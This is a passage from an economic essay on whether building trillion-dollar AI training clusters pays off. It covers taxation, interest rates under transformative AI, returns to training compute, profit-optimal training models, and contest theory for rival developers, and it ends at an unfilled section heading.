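AI might eventually supply those resources as well. But by then AI systems could probably build other AI systems, and Amodei concedes that this might leave no firm with lasting protection from competitors. He places that stage well after the arrival of the very capable AI he expects. If he is right about the effect on competition, developers could keep the smallest share of the value from the systems that create the most, unless one firm's lead became permanent.

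### Taxes and seizure

In the original example, the firm's expected gain of $1 trillion comes from a 20 percent chance of $5 trillion. If the project succeeded, a legislature deciding what to tax would see the $5 trillion and have little reason to consider the earlier 80 percent chance of earning nothing.

An ordinary profits tax does limited harm if the firm can deduct the whole cost of the cluster from its other income, because the treasury then shares the loss if the project fails. But a special tax that took half of the winner's $5 trillion would cut the expected gain to $0.5 trillion, too little to justify building. The United States taxed excess profits at rates of up to 95 percent during the Second World War. A 30 percent chance of outright seizure would cut the expected gain to $0.7 trillion, which is also too little.

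The economist Basil Halperin, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), said the ideal in theory would be to tax those who gain from AI without too much inefficiency and share the proceeds with everyone, but he had no clear picture of how governments would do it.

Kung and Paron give some evidence on the other side in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, pointing out that Congress responded to the budget surpluses of the late 1990s with tax cuts in 2001 and 2003. But those surpluses came from growth across the economy. A single firm earning $2.5 trillion a year, about 8 percent of American GDP, would attract much more hostility, and a legislature seems unlikely to leave it alone.

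### What money is worth in a richer world

Money that the firm keeps after tax could still be worth less than it looks, because it would arrive when its investors were already much richer. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a standard rule for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

r = δ + θg.

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer, and δ combines impatience with the risk of dying before spending the money. With δ at 1 percent and θ at 1, growth of 1 percent gives an interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

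People who expect to be rich soon, or to die soon, have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest. Both the hope that AI will bring explosive growth and the fear that it will cause human extinction should therefore raise interest rates.

For the trillion-dollar cluster, this matters most if the firm would never get transformative AI without it. The firm's chance of a permanent income from AI was worth $10 trillion at a 5 percent discount rate, but it is worth about $1.6 trillion at 31 percent. The firm should still build the cluster, but its expected gain is much smaller.

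If the firm's income grew along with the economy, that growth would offset the higher rate completely when θ is 1 and only partly when θ is larger. This is why Chow and colleagues find that share prices could rise or fall. If fast growth began only when the firm's income did, the economy would grow at its ordinary rate until then, and the discount on the first payments would hardly change.

The evidence linking real interest rates to later growth comes mainly from inflation-linked bonds. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next ten years or more, and surveys of forecasters in 89 countries gave similar results. But the bond data cover only a few decades, the periods overlap, and none of these countries was growing at close to 30 percent a year.

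Bond markets haven't behaved as though investors expected such growth. In the January 2023 essay that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that the American 30-year real interest rate ended 2022 at 1.6 percent. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years or markets had badly mispriced it. By March 2026 the rate was 2.75 percent, which Halperin called the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. He thought rates could rule out an early jump to 30 percent growth, but that it would be hard to tell from them whether investors expected 5 percent.

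AI doesn't seem to explain the rise in the long-run real interest rate. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, added up the changes in four estimates of that rate during the three days around each major AI release. The estimates had risen by roughly a percentage point since 2020, but they fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around the releases.

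Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found the same pattern around 30 AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Bond yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases that led forecasters on Metaculus to expect general AI sooner. On the simplest reading of the rule, investors responded to good news about AI by expecting slower growth, or by thinking extinction or extreme abundance less likely.

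Kung and Paron offer another explanation. They argue that faster growth would improve the American government's finances and make its bonds safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. The gains from AI may also go mostly to people who own risky assets, while the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to do worse. In Caleb Maresca's model of such unequal gains, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarizes the model.

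Chow and colleagues had already answered the point about inequality, arguing that asset prices mainly reflect the wishes of the rich, who would want to spend their future wealth early, and that growth of 30 percent couldn't happen without benefiting nearly everyone. Maresca himself had found the opposite effect in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025). In that model, each household's share of the automated labor depends on its wealth when AI arrives, and interest rates rise beforehand. The direction of the effect therefore depends heavily on who gets the gains. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fall around the release of closed models and rise around the release of open-weight ones, which is what one would expect if open models spread the gains more widely.

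Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that "economic growth" isn't a single thing. The paper by Chow and colleagues allows for one version of this objection. If AI keeps creating new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar could stay valuable no matter how rich they become, and fast growth wouldn't raise interest rates.

A low interest rate on safe assets wouldn't necessarily help the firm, because profits from AI are risky. In Maresca's model, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent. If the firm's two additional years of income began five years after it paid for the cluster, a 20 percent discount rate would cut the expected gain from $1 trillion to about $370 billion.

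### What a state would collect

A state can benefit from AI without selling it, because it collects tax on the incomes that AI raises. If it acts for its citizens, it also counts the income they keep after tax. But it gains little from the benefits that go to people abroad.

The United States produces about 27 percent of world output. If the value of transformative AI is spread in the same proportion, $6.75 trillion of the $25 trillion a year would go to Americans. Suppose the government taxes a fifth of that amount. The same cluster, with its 20 percent chance of bringing transformative AI forward by two years, then has the following value to each possible spender, before discounting.

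| Spender | Share of world value | Expected gain from a $1 trillion cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Firm with Nordhaus's share | 2 percent | $0.2 trillion |
| US treasury, counting only taxes | 5.4 percent | $0.54 trillion |
| Firm in the original example | 10 percent | $1 trillion |
| United States, counting all domestic income | 27 percent | $2.7 trillion |

A government that cared only about its budget wouldn't build the cluster, but one that counted its citizens' incomes could justify paying up to $2.7 trillion, or 9 percent of a year's GDP. If an American firm ran the cluster and kept 10 percent of the value created abroad, its foreign profits would add another $0.7 trillion. A windfall tax could ruin the project for shareholders, but for the country it would only move money between citizens. Citizens of a richer country would still value an extra dollar less, just as shareholders would.

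A country's size matters because the cluster costs the same whoever builds it. A country with a tenth of America's output would also gain 9 percent of its own GDP, but that is only $0.27 trillion, so it would need partners. Even a large state has some reason to let others pay, since its citizens would benefit from AI built elsewhere. It might also need to pay only part of the cost. A firm with a 5 percent share would expect to gain $0.5 trillion, so a subsidy of the remaining $0.5 trillion would be enough to get the cluster built.

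The effect on the budget alone could be larger than the table suggests if AI raised growth permanently. Kung and Paron cite the Congressional Budget Office's rule that productivity growth 0.1 percentage points slower each year would reduce government revenue by $572 billion over a decade, but mandatory spending, on programs such as Social Security and Medicare, by only $43 billion. They estimate that growth 0.1 points faster would add $1.3 trillion to the present value of the surpluses that back the national debt, which is more than the cluster would cost. However, this gain depends on rising household incomes pushing people into higher tax brackets. If AI replaced wages with corporate profits, the government would have to change its tax system to collect as much.

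## What a further tenfold increase in training compute would buy

A firm considering the $1 trillion cluster could build a $100 billion one instead. The extra $900 billion is worth spending only if ten times as much training compute (the number of operations in a training run) would raise the firm's expected payoff by more than that amount.

### Equal gains at ten times the price

A language model learns by predicting the next word or word fragment in a text, and its loss measures how wrong those predictions are. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate the loss to compute. In the best-known one, which OpenAI researchers published in 2020, the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. By this formula, ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

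No model could remove the part of the loss that comes from the unpredictability of the text. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, set that part aside and calculate from a later scaling law that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times the compute. A tenfold increase would lower the error rate by about 30 percent. Scores on ability tests also tend to rise by a similar amount with each tenfold increase, until they approach the maximum. Performance is therefore roughly proportional to the logarithm of compute, and going from $100 billion to $1 trillion buys about the same improvement as going from $1 billion to $10 billion.

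The philosopher Toby Ord argues that returns to training compute diminish steeply, and even more steeply for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. His *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) compares charts that OpenAI released for its o1 and o3 models. Letting a model think for 100 times as long typically raised its score on a mathematics exam from about 20 to 80 percent. Getting the same gain from reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times as much training. Ord estimates that a gain as large as the one between successive numbered GPT models would take a million times as much reinforcement learning.

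The early gains from reinforcement learning were cheap because it started as perhaps one percent of the cost of training. Once it costs as much as the rest of training, increasing it tenfold multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord thought that xAI's Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025 and that other developers were close to it.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast and that the data on reinforcement learning are limited. Ord's slopes do come from a few charts by one company, some without numbers on the compute axis. Progress also continued after he wrote. By September 2026, according to Friar's *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026), an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. But such a result doesn't show how much of the improvement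 came from additional compute.

Returns look better when measured by the length of the tasks AI can finish. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) defines this length as the time a skilled person would need for software tasks that an AI system completes half the time. The paper compares larger and smaller models in two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, with the same training methods used within each family. Task length rose in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.454, so models trained with ten times the compute could complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. Two families are a small sample, and the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models.

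That gain is much larger than the error rates suggest. If every step of a long task has to succeed, reducing errors by 30 percent makes the longest feasible task only about 1.4 times as long. The loss is evidently a poor guide to how much more useful work a bigger model can do.

Customers' needs also determine how long a lead lasts. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argued in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that diminishing returns would eventually leave even the biggest spenders with little advantage. A year later, Fogelson and colleagues, from the same group, qualified this with the example of two engineers. One checks an AI system's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes. Cheap models eventually satisfy this engineer, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent. The other wants the system to work alone on ever longer projects, and may always have a reason to pay for the largest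 model.

### Whether value rises faster than ability

In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, accepts that a model's intelligence grows only with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. But he argues that the value of steadily increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", so he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

Suppose each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the value of the model by m. If m is 10, value grows as fast as cost, but if m is 5, cost eventually exceeds value, however valuable the first models were. Altman claims that m keeps growing, which would make each further increase easier to justify than the last.

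By Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, value would have to rise about 4.6-fold with each doubling of task length to keep pace with the cost of compute. If customers paid according to the hours of human work saved on each task, value would only double, so long tasks would have to be worth much more per hour than short ones. That could happen if a system that finished whole projects made supervisors unnecessary or did work that no group of people could do, but Altman offers no measurement of this.

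OpenAI's finance chief reported in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that the company's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while annual revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. She concluded that revenue "directly tracks available compute".

In these figures, revenue grows in proportion to computing capacity, at about $10 billion per gigawatt. The figures cover all of OpenAI's computing, including the chips that serve customers. A company that signs up ten times as many users needs about ten times as many of those chips, even if its models never improve. The figures are consistent with Altman's claim, but they would look much the same if bigger training runs added little.

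Falling prices complicate the argument further. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80 percent, so customers would have to use five times as much of it for revenue to stay the same. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) argues that cheaper intelligence makes more work worth doing. This is probably true, but much of the benefit would go to customers rather than to OpenAI.

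Epoch AI gives a more precise reason why returns could increase. A developer pays to train a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. If more training also reduces the computation needed for each piece of work, output is proportional to

I × T^c,

where T is the compute used for training, I is the compute used to run the model, and c is about 1, with substantial uncertainty. Ten times as much of both would produce a hundred times the output. However, training can replace running costs only over a few orders of magnitude, and the price of the work would fall as the supply grew. Past some level of training, a model already does a given task about as efficiently as possible.

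### What professionals gained from larger models

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) measured the economic effect of compute directly. In a preregistered experiment, 300 professional translators did 1,800 tasks, either unaided or with one of 13 language models. Each tenfold increase in the compute used to train the model reduced the time per task by 12.3 percent and raised earnings per minute, including bonuses for quality, by 16.1 percent. Slower translators saved 21.1 percent of their time for each tenfold increase, while faster ones saved 4.9 percent.

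Merali ran a larger experiment a year later for a second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025). Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers worked on tasks from their own professions, either alone or with one of 13 randomly assigned models, and experienced professionals graded the results. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8 percent.

Merali attributes 56 percent of that gain to compute and the rest to better algorithms, but the split is uncertain. A tenfold increase in compute reduced the time by about 6 percent, but a difference that large could easily have arisen by chance (p ≈ 0.31). The gains were also smaller, and statistically indistinguishable from zero, on tasks that needed several steps with outside tools. However, participants had only a basic chat interface, and systems built for such tasks would probably have done better.

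When the models worked alone, their average grade rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best scored above 6. People working with a model scored about 4.3 regardless of which model they used. They improved the drafts of weak models but made those of strong models worse. If this also happens outside the experiment, a firm selling assistants would earn little from a larger model's better output, while a firm selling finished work would earn much more.

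Suppose that every office worker used AI, that their wages came to $20 trillion a year, and that ten times the compute saved 6 percent of their time. The saving would be worth $1.2 trillion a year. A firm that kept a tenth of it would earn $120 billion a year and need seven and a half years to recover the extra $900 billion. By Merali's estimates, better algorithms alone would deliver the same saving in less than two years.

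Merali also projects that AI could raise American productivity by about 20 percent over ten years, far more than Acemoglu expects. Existing models would provide about 9 percentage points of that if everyone with suitable work used them. The rest depends on the yearly gains continuing, and training compute was growing about sixfold a year in the period he studied. Five more years at that pace would multiply it by more than 8,000. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the computing cost of the largest recent runs at about $500 million. Even if compute per dollar improved by 35 percent a year, the run that Merali's projection assumes would cost more than $900 billion. Because his estimate assumes that somebody pays for such a run, it can't show that the run would be worth its price.

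### How much training maximizes profit

*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) connects the scaling laws to a firm's accounts. The firm is a monopolist that sells tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for. It chooses how many parameters its model has (n), how much text to train it on (d) and how many tokens to sell (t).

The quality of the model is

q = min(a·n^α, b·d^β),

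where a and b measure how efficiently the training method uses parameters and text, and α and β are both about 0.3. Quality depends on whichever of the two quantities is in shorter supply, so the firm has to increase both together. Ten times the compute pays for about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text, which raises quality by about 41 percent.

The price of a token depends on quality and on the number sold:

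p = ω·f(q) − δ·t, with f(q) = (1 − q^(−γ))/γ.

Here ω measures how much customers will pay for quality, and δ measures how fast the price falls as the firm sells more. Each customer needs some minimum quality before buying, so a better model attracts people who had no use for the last one. The exponent γ describes how quickly the supply of such people runs out. At γ = −1 the supply never runs out, and the highest price the firm can charge rises linearly with quality. At γ = 0 that price rises only with the logarithm of quality. Above zero it approaches a maximum, and once it is close, better models are worth almost nothing extra.

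Training takes about 6nd operations and producing a token about 2n. If a dollar buys E operations, the firm's profit is

π = p·t − (6nd + 2nt)/E.

For each model, the firm sells tokens until selling another would no longer add to profit. It then increases n and d together until the extra income no longer covers the extra cost of training and running the model. This problem has no simple exact solution, so Hao and Merrill calculate an upper limit on how fast the best training budget can grow as chips and algorithms improve.

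They compare this limit with recent annual trends: training compute has grown fivefold, operations per dollar by 37 percent and algorithmic efficiency threefold. At γ = 0, the limit is about fourfold growth a year, so they conclude that firms are increasing training compute too fast. Fivefold growth fits within the limit only if γ is about −0.77 or lower, which means customers' willingness to pay for further improvements barely diminishes as quality rises. At that value, doubling the quality of an already good model raises the most a customer would pay by about 70 percent.

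But the limit applies to dollars, while the fivefold growth is in operations. Because each dollar buys 37 percent more operations every year, spending has grown only about 3.6-fold, which is within the limit even at γ = 0. Using this figure in the formula that gave −0.77 changes the break-even value to about −0.62. Justifying recent growth in spending therefore requires less optimism about demand than the published result suggests. The limit is only an upper bound on the growth rate of spending, so a firm could stay within it and still spend too much.

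For the trillion-dollar cluster, the size of the market matters more than past growth. With γ = −0.77 and small running costs, ten times the compute would raise the firm's income by about 70 percent, because the firm could charge more and sell more tokens. The extra $900 billion would pay off only if the model from the $100 billion cluster was already going to earn about $1.3 trillion over its life. If demand instead rose in a straight line, income would double, and lifetime earnings of $900 billion from that model would be enough.

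The argument for more compute fails if the firm has no more useful text. The best number of parameters then depends on the text available, and a larger model brings no further improvement, so the firm should spend less on training as chips get cheaper. If chips stop improving while text remains plentiful, spending can still grow as algorithms get better, but by less than fivefold a year even if demand doesn't diminish at all.

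Hao and Merrill leave out competition and the possibility that AI speeds up its own improvement. They also exclude values of γ below −1, where each gain in quality is worth more than the one before. Altman's argument depends on something like such a value, so their model shows what his claim would require but does not test it.

### When the payoff comes all at once

In these models, every improvement brings in a few more customers. The payoff from transformative AI might instead depend on crossing a threshold. A system that could do 95 percent of a job but still needed a person to check everything might save little, while a slightly better one might replace the whole workforce. A firm could then see poor returns from several tenfold increases and an enormous return from the next. The expected return on the next increase would therefore depend mainly on the chance that it crosses the threshold.

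Nobody knows the chance that another tenfold increase in training compute would produce transformative AI, and Cotra's estimates of the compute required differed by thirteen orders of magnitude. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is equally likely to lie in each of the ten orders of magnitude above a $1 billion cluster. If a firm has already reached $100 billion without finding it, eight remain, and the next tenfold increase has a one in eight chance of reaching it.

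We again assume that the firm's share of transformative AI is worth $2.5 trillion a year. We also assume that prices and algorithms stay the same and that the cluster earns nothing before the firm reaches the threshold. Reaching it is then worth $5 trillion if the firm would otherwise have done so two years later, and $50 trillion if it would never have done so.

| Increase in cluster cost | Extra cost | Chance of success | Gain if two years earlier | Gain if otherwise never |
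|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $9 billion | 10 percent | $0.5 trillion | $5 trillion |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | $90 billion | 11 percent | $0.56 trillion | $5.6 trillion |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | $900 billion | 12.5 percent | $0.63 trillion | $6.3 trillion |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | $9 trillion | 14 percent | $0.71 trillion | $7.1 trillion |

Each failure rules out the lower estimates of how much compute is needed, so the next tenfold increase is slightly more likely to succeed, but it costs ten times as much. The increase to $1 trillion is expected to make money only with the larger payoff, and the increase to $10 trillion is expected to lose money with either.

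The firm doesn't have to increase its budget by exactly ten times, though. If each order of magnitude has a chance p of containing the threshold and the prize is V, an extra dollar on a cluster costing C is worth p·V/(C × 2.3), where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. The firm should stop when this falls to one dollar, at

C = p·V/2.3.

With p at 12.5 percent, the best size is about $270 billion (just under one percent of US GDP) for the $5 trillion prize and $2.7 trillion (about 9 percent) for the $50 trillion prize.

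In the running example, if the 20 percent chance applies to the increase from $100 billion to $1 trillion, the increase has an expected gain of $1 trillion and an extra cost of $900 billion, for an expected profit of $100 billion. A cluster costing about $430 billion would bring an expected profit of $300 billion on the extra spending. The firm would choose the full $1 trillion only if it put the chance at 46 percent, which means expecting the threshold within about the next two orders of magnitude.

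Spreading the probability evenly across successive tenfold increases only expresses ignorance about how much compute is enough. A firm whose latest model nearly replaced its own programmers would reasonably put more of the probability on the next increase. A firm should put less there if its models kept failing for reasons unrelated to scale, and it might then doubt that any amount of compute would be enough.

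If the $100 billion cluster is enough to reach human-level work, as Aschenbrenner thinks likely, the other $900 billion has to buy something beyond that. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* speculatively estimates that once AI matches top human experts, each tenfold increase in effective compute might provide three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more able relative to people in the profession. The ability estimate is based partly on comparing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams that people also take, so using it here requires extrapolating well beyond the human range. If it is roughly right, the gain would be very valuable in research, where the best people accomplish far more than the average, and much less valuable in work that is already done well enough.

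### Buying compute while algorithms improve

Better algorithms may soon yield the same gains as a bigger budget. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If compute per dollar also improves by 35 percent a year, then in about 20 months at the slow rate, or six months at the fast one, a $100 billion cluster could match what a $1 trillion cluster could do today.

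The extra $900 billion would then buy a lead of at most 20 months. At $2.5 trillion a year, that lead is worth about $4.1 trillion, so a one in eight chance of it is worth about $500 billion. If the lead is six months, the same chance is worth about $160 billion. Fast progress in algorithms makes transformative AI arrive sooner, but it also makes a tenfold increase in training compute, the most expensive way to speed its arrival, a worse investment.

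Recent evidence suggests that how much a firm gains from better algorithms depends on how much it spends on training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the improvement from algorithms appears only at large scale. Developers with the largest training runs became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while small developers gained little more from better algorithms than from better hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the amount of training compute limits how far better algorithms can raise ability. The firm would then need a bigger cluster to benefit from new methods, even if AI systems invented brilliant ones.

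Researchers also need compute to find better algorithms. If experiments on computers are the only input to this research, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, halving the growth of compute would also halve the growth in the length of tasks that AI can do. Including the work of human researchers makes the reduction slightly smaller, about 45 percent.

Some improvements need hardly any training compute. OpenAI reports that better handling of earlier reasoning and context raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a public set of reasoning puzzles from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut its output to a sixth, without changing the model. A developer with many such improvements available should pursue them before paying for a tenfold larger run.

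If better algorithms come from experiments, a firm with a very large cluster may gain more by dividing it among thousands of experiments than by training one model on all of it. The firm could then have good reason to spend several percent of GDP on compute while its largest training run cost less than Cotra's ceiling of one percent of GDP.

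## How much rivals would spend against each other

Building a larger cluster improves a firm's chance of winning by bringing it closer to the compute that transformative AI requires and by putting it ahead of other firms. The estimates so far mainly include the first effect. The second can justify heavy spending even if the extra money brings the technology no closer, because a firm also gains by taking the prize from a rival.

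Economists call a competition a contest when rivals can't recover what they spend, whether or not they win. Frontier AI has this feature. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that developers pay to train a model before they know its commercial value, and that a firm that finishes second doesn't get its money back. Rent dissipation is the fraction of a prize's value that rivals together spend trying to win it.

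### The basic result

The standard model comes from Gordon Tullock, who in 1980 treated a contest as a lottery in which each dollar buys one ticket. If a firm spends x and its rivals together spend Y, its chance of winning a prize worth V is x/(x + Y), and its expected profit is

V × x/(x + Y) − x.

Another dollar raises the firm's chance of winning by Y/(x + Y)². The firm stops when that extra chance is worth exactly one dollar:

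V × Y/(x + Y)² = 1.

If there are n equal rivals and all of them follow this rule, they all spend the same amount, so Y is (n − 1)x. Each rival then spends

x = V(n − 1)/n²,

and together they spend V(n − 1)/n. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, proves that this is the only set of budgets from which no rival would want to depart.

The firm in the running example would earn $10 trillion in four years if it kept $2.5 trillion a year from transformative AI. For a prize of that size, the formula gives the following amounts.

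| Number of rivals | Each spends | Share of one year's US GDP | All spend | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.5 trillion | 8 percent | $5 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| 3 | $2.2 trillion | 7 percent | $6.7 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 4 | $1.9 trillion | 6 percent | $7.5 trillion | $0.6 trillion |
| 10 | $0.9 trillion | 3 percent | $9 trillion | $0.1 trillion |

Adding rivals raises total spending but lowers what each one spends. A forecaster who wants a ceiling on one actor's budget therefore has reason to set it lower for a crowded race than for a race between two. Even so, every firm in the table spends well over one percent of GDP. With three rivals, the prize has to exceed only $1.35 trillion for each to spend more than one percent. But these budgets cover everything a firm does to win, so the largest training run would take only part of the money.

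Corchón also lets firms decide whether to compete. They join until competing pays no better than their best alternative. If that alternative is worth $100 billion to each firm, ten firms join. Together they spend $9 trillion and give up alternatives worth another $1 trillion, which adds up to the whole prize.

The lottery assumes that a firm with twice a rival's budget has twice the rival's chance of winning. Other versions raise each firm's spending to some power before comparing them. With a power of 0.5, a firm that outspends a rival four to one has only twice the rival's chance, and three rivals spend $3.3 trillion in all. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) shows that rivals' combined spending equals the full value of the prize once the power reaches 1.5 with three rivals, or 2 with two. Nobody has measured the power for AI. The diminishing returns to training compute suggest that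 it is low, but it could be high if a small lead in ability decides who gets the customers.

### When the biggest budget always wins

As the exponent on spending rises without limit, the lottery becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder is certain to win and everyone pays what they bid.

In an all-pay auction, where losers also pay their bids, no fixed budget is safe. If a firm planned to spend $4 trillion, a rival could win by spending slightly more, and the first firm would then do better to top that or stay out. Firms therefore have to be unpredictable. In *The all-pay auction with complete information*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) show that if two firms both value the prize at $10 trillion, each picks its budget at random between zero and $10 trillion. Each spends $5 trillion on average, so their expected total spending equals the value of the prize and neither expects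 a profit. With three or more such firms, there are many possible equilibria, but the expected total is $10 trillion in all of them.

That is an average over many auctions. In any one auction between two firms, the total could be close to nothing or close to $20 trillion. If AI developers spent more in total than the prize turned out to be worth, that wouldn't prove any of them had miscalculated.

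### Patent races

Competition between AI developers is closer to a patent race than to a lottery or an auction. Spending in a patent race affects both who makes the discovery and how soon, while spending in a lottery or an auction only decides who gets a prize that already exists.

*Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) gives numerical examples with two firms. Each firm chooses how fast to work, and doubling the pace quadruples its annual cost. If the winner takes everything, each firm works about twice as fast as it would if the two cooperated. The expected time to discovery falls from nearly six years to three, while the pair's expected combined spending, before discounting, rises from under a fifth of the prize to a little over a third. The pair would be about 13 percent better off if they slowed to the cooperative pace.

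If the loser can copy the discovery immediately and for free, both firms work too slowly because each would rather let the other pay. The discovery takes almost seven years, when less than four would be best for the pair. Doraszelski shows that two such firms overspend only when losing is worse than still being in the race, and underspend when losing is better. Whether rivalry raises or lowers spending therefore depends on how quickly the loser can copy the discovery.

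### What keeps the total below the prize

The rivals in these calculations were equal, and real ones aren't. In the lottery, the total for m active rivals who value the prize differently is

(m − 1) / (1/V₁ + 1/V₂ + … + 1/Vₘ).

In the lottery, two firms that each value the prize at $10 trillion spend $5 trillion in total. If one of them values it at $5 trillion instead, the total falls to $3.3 trillion. That firm spends less because each ticket is worth less to it, and its rival can also spend less because it faces less opposition. The rival spends $2.2 trillion and wins two times out of three. In the all-pay auction, the same change cuts the expected total from $10 trillion to $3.75 trillion.

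A firm can value the prize less because it would keep a smaller share of the profits, or because it is worse at turning money into progress. A firm that pays twice as much for the same computing power behaves like one with half as much to win.

Some firms won't compete. In the lottery, a firm stays out if winning would be worth no more to it than its rivals' total spending. If two leaders were spending $5 trillion between them, a third firm that stood to gain $4 trillion from winning would spend nothing. In the auction, a firm stays out whenever two others value the prize more than it does.

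Budget limits matter more as the prize grows. If none of three equal rivals could raise more than $1 trillion, they would spend a total of $3 trillion instead of $6.7 trillion. Each would still want to spend more, since another dollar would bring it an expected $2.20. A limit on only one firm would have much less effect. The other two would increase their spending slightly, to $2.4 trillion each, for a total of about $5.9 trillion.

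Kuhle (2026), in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans*, thinks AI companies are already near such limits. In his model of education, each further unit of skill earns more than the last, so people invest everything they can borrow. He applies this by analogy to companies training AI. As evidence, he cites plans by the five hyperscalers for about $700 billion of AI capital expenditure in 2026. Google planned to spend $185 billion, compared with a cash flow of $165 billion the year before. These companies are spending up to their means, but they could be doing so simply because they expect good returns from their customers. Kuhle doesn't test whether returns to AI ability rise in the way his model assumes.

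Rivals also spend less when losers get something, because only the difference between winning and losing matters in the lottery. If the winner gets $10 trillion and each loser $4 trillion, three rivals spend $4 trillion in total, as they would for a $6 trillion prize with nothing for the losers. According to *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions*, when k identical prizes are on offer, the k firms that value them most can all expect a profit, whereas with a single prize at most one firm can.

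### Leads that last and leads that don't

AI developers release a model, see how it compares with the others, and then decide what to spend on the next one, rather than making a single bid. In *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) study contests of this kind, in which two rivals fight a series of battles and the overall winner takes the prize.

Suppose two firms compete for $10 trillion in a best-of-three contest in which each battle is a Tullock lottery. By the formulas Deng and colleagues use, the firms together spend $3.3 trillion on the first battle. The loser then spends only $0.5 trillion on the second, because winning it would just earn a chance to fight a third. The leader spends $1.4 trillion, which gives it a three in four chance of winning that battle and the contest. If the loser draws level, the two spend $5 trillion on the last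 battle. On average, they spend $6.4 trillion over the whole contest. That is more than the $5 trillion they would spend on a single lottery, but much less than the prize, because the contest usually ends before the third battle.

In April 2026, Deng and colleagues proved that rivals never spend the whole prize, on average, in any such contest that can end after a finite number of battles. For Tullock battles, the fraction they spend is less than

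1 − (1/4)^L,

where L is the smallest number of battles that can settle the contest. This limit is 94 percent for a best-of-three and over 99.9 percent when L is 5, so for long contests the theorem by itself rules out very little.

They have a stronger result for contests in which the number of victories matters but their order doesn't, such as a tug-of-war, which a firm wins by getting a fixed number of battles ahead. In these contests, an early victory never loses its effect. As the gap widens, the laggard gives up, and the leader wins the remaining battles while spending little. A fixed fraction of the prize remains unspent, however many battles the contest requires.

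The opposite happens when leads keep getting reversed. If a firm has to win many battles in a row, one defeat wipes out its progress, so the laggard always has a reason to continue. Total spending can then come arbitrarily close to the full value of the prize. Deng and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when each rival will almost certainly fall far behind at some point before the contest ends. They suggest that markets with repeated technological upheavals fit this pattern, citing Kodak and Nokia, whose leads in film and simple mobile phones counted for little once the technology changed.

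If a single breakthrough decided the contest, rivals would therefore spend heavily early on and little afterward. A series of new methods, each giving laggards another chance, could lead rivals to spend a combined amount close to the full value of the prize. The rapid rise of reinforcement learning looks more like the second pattern.

### Spending more than the theory predicts

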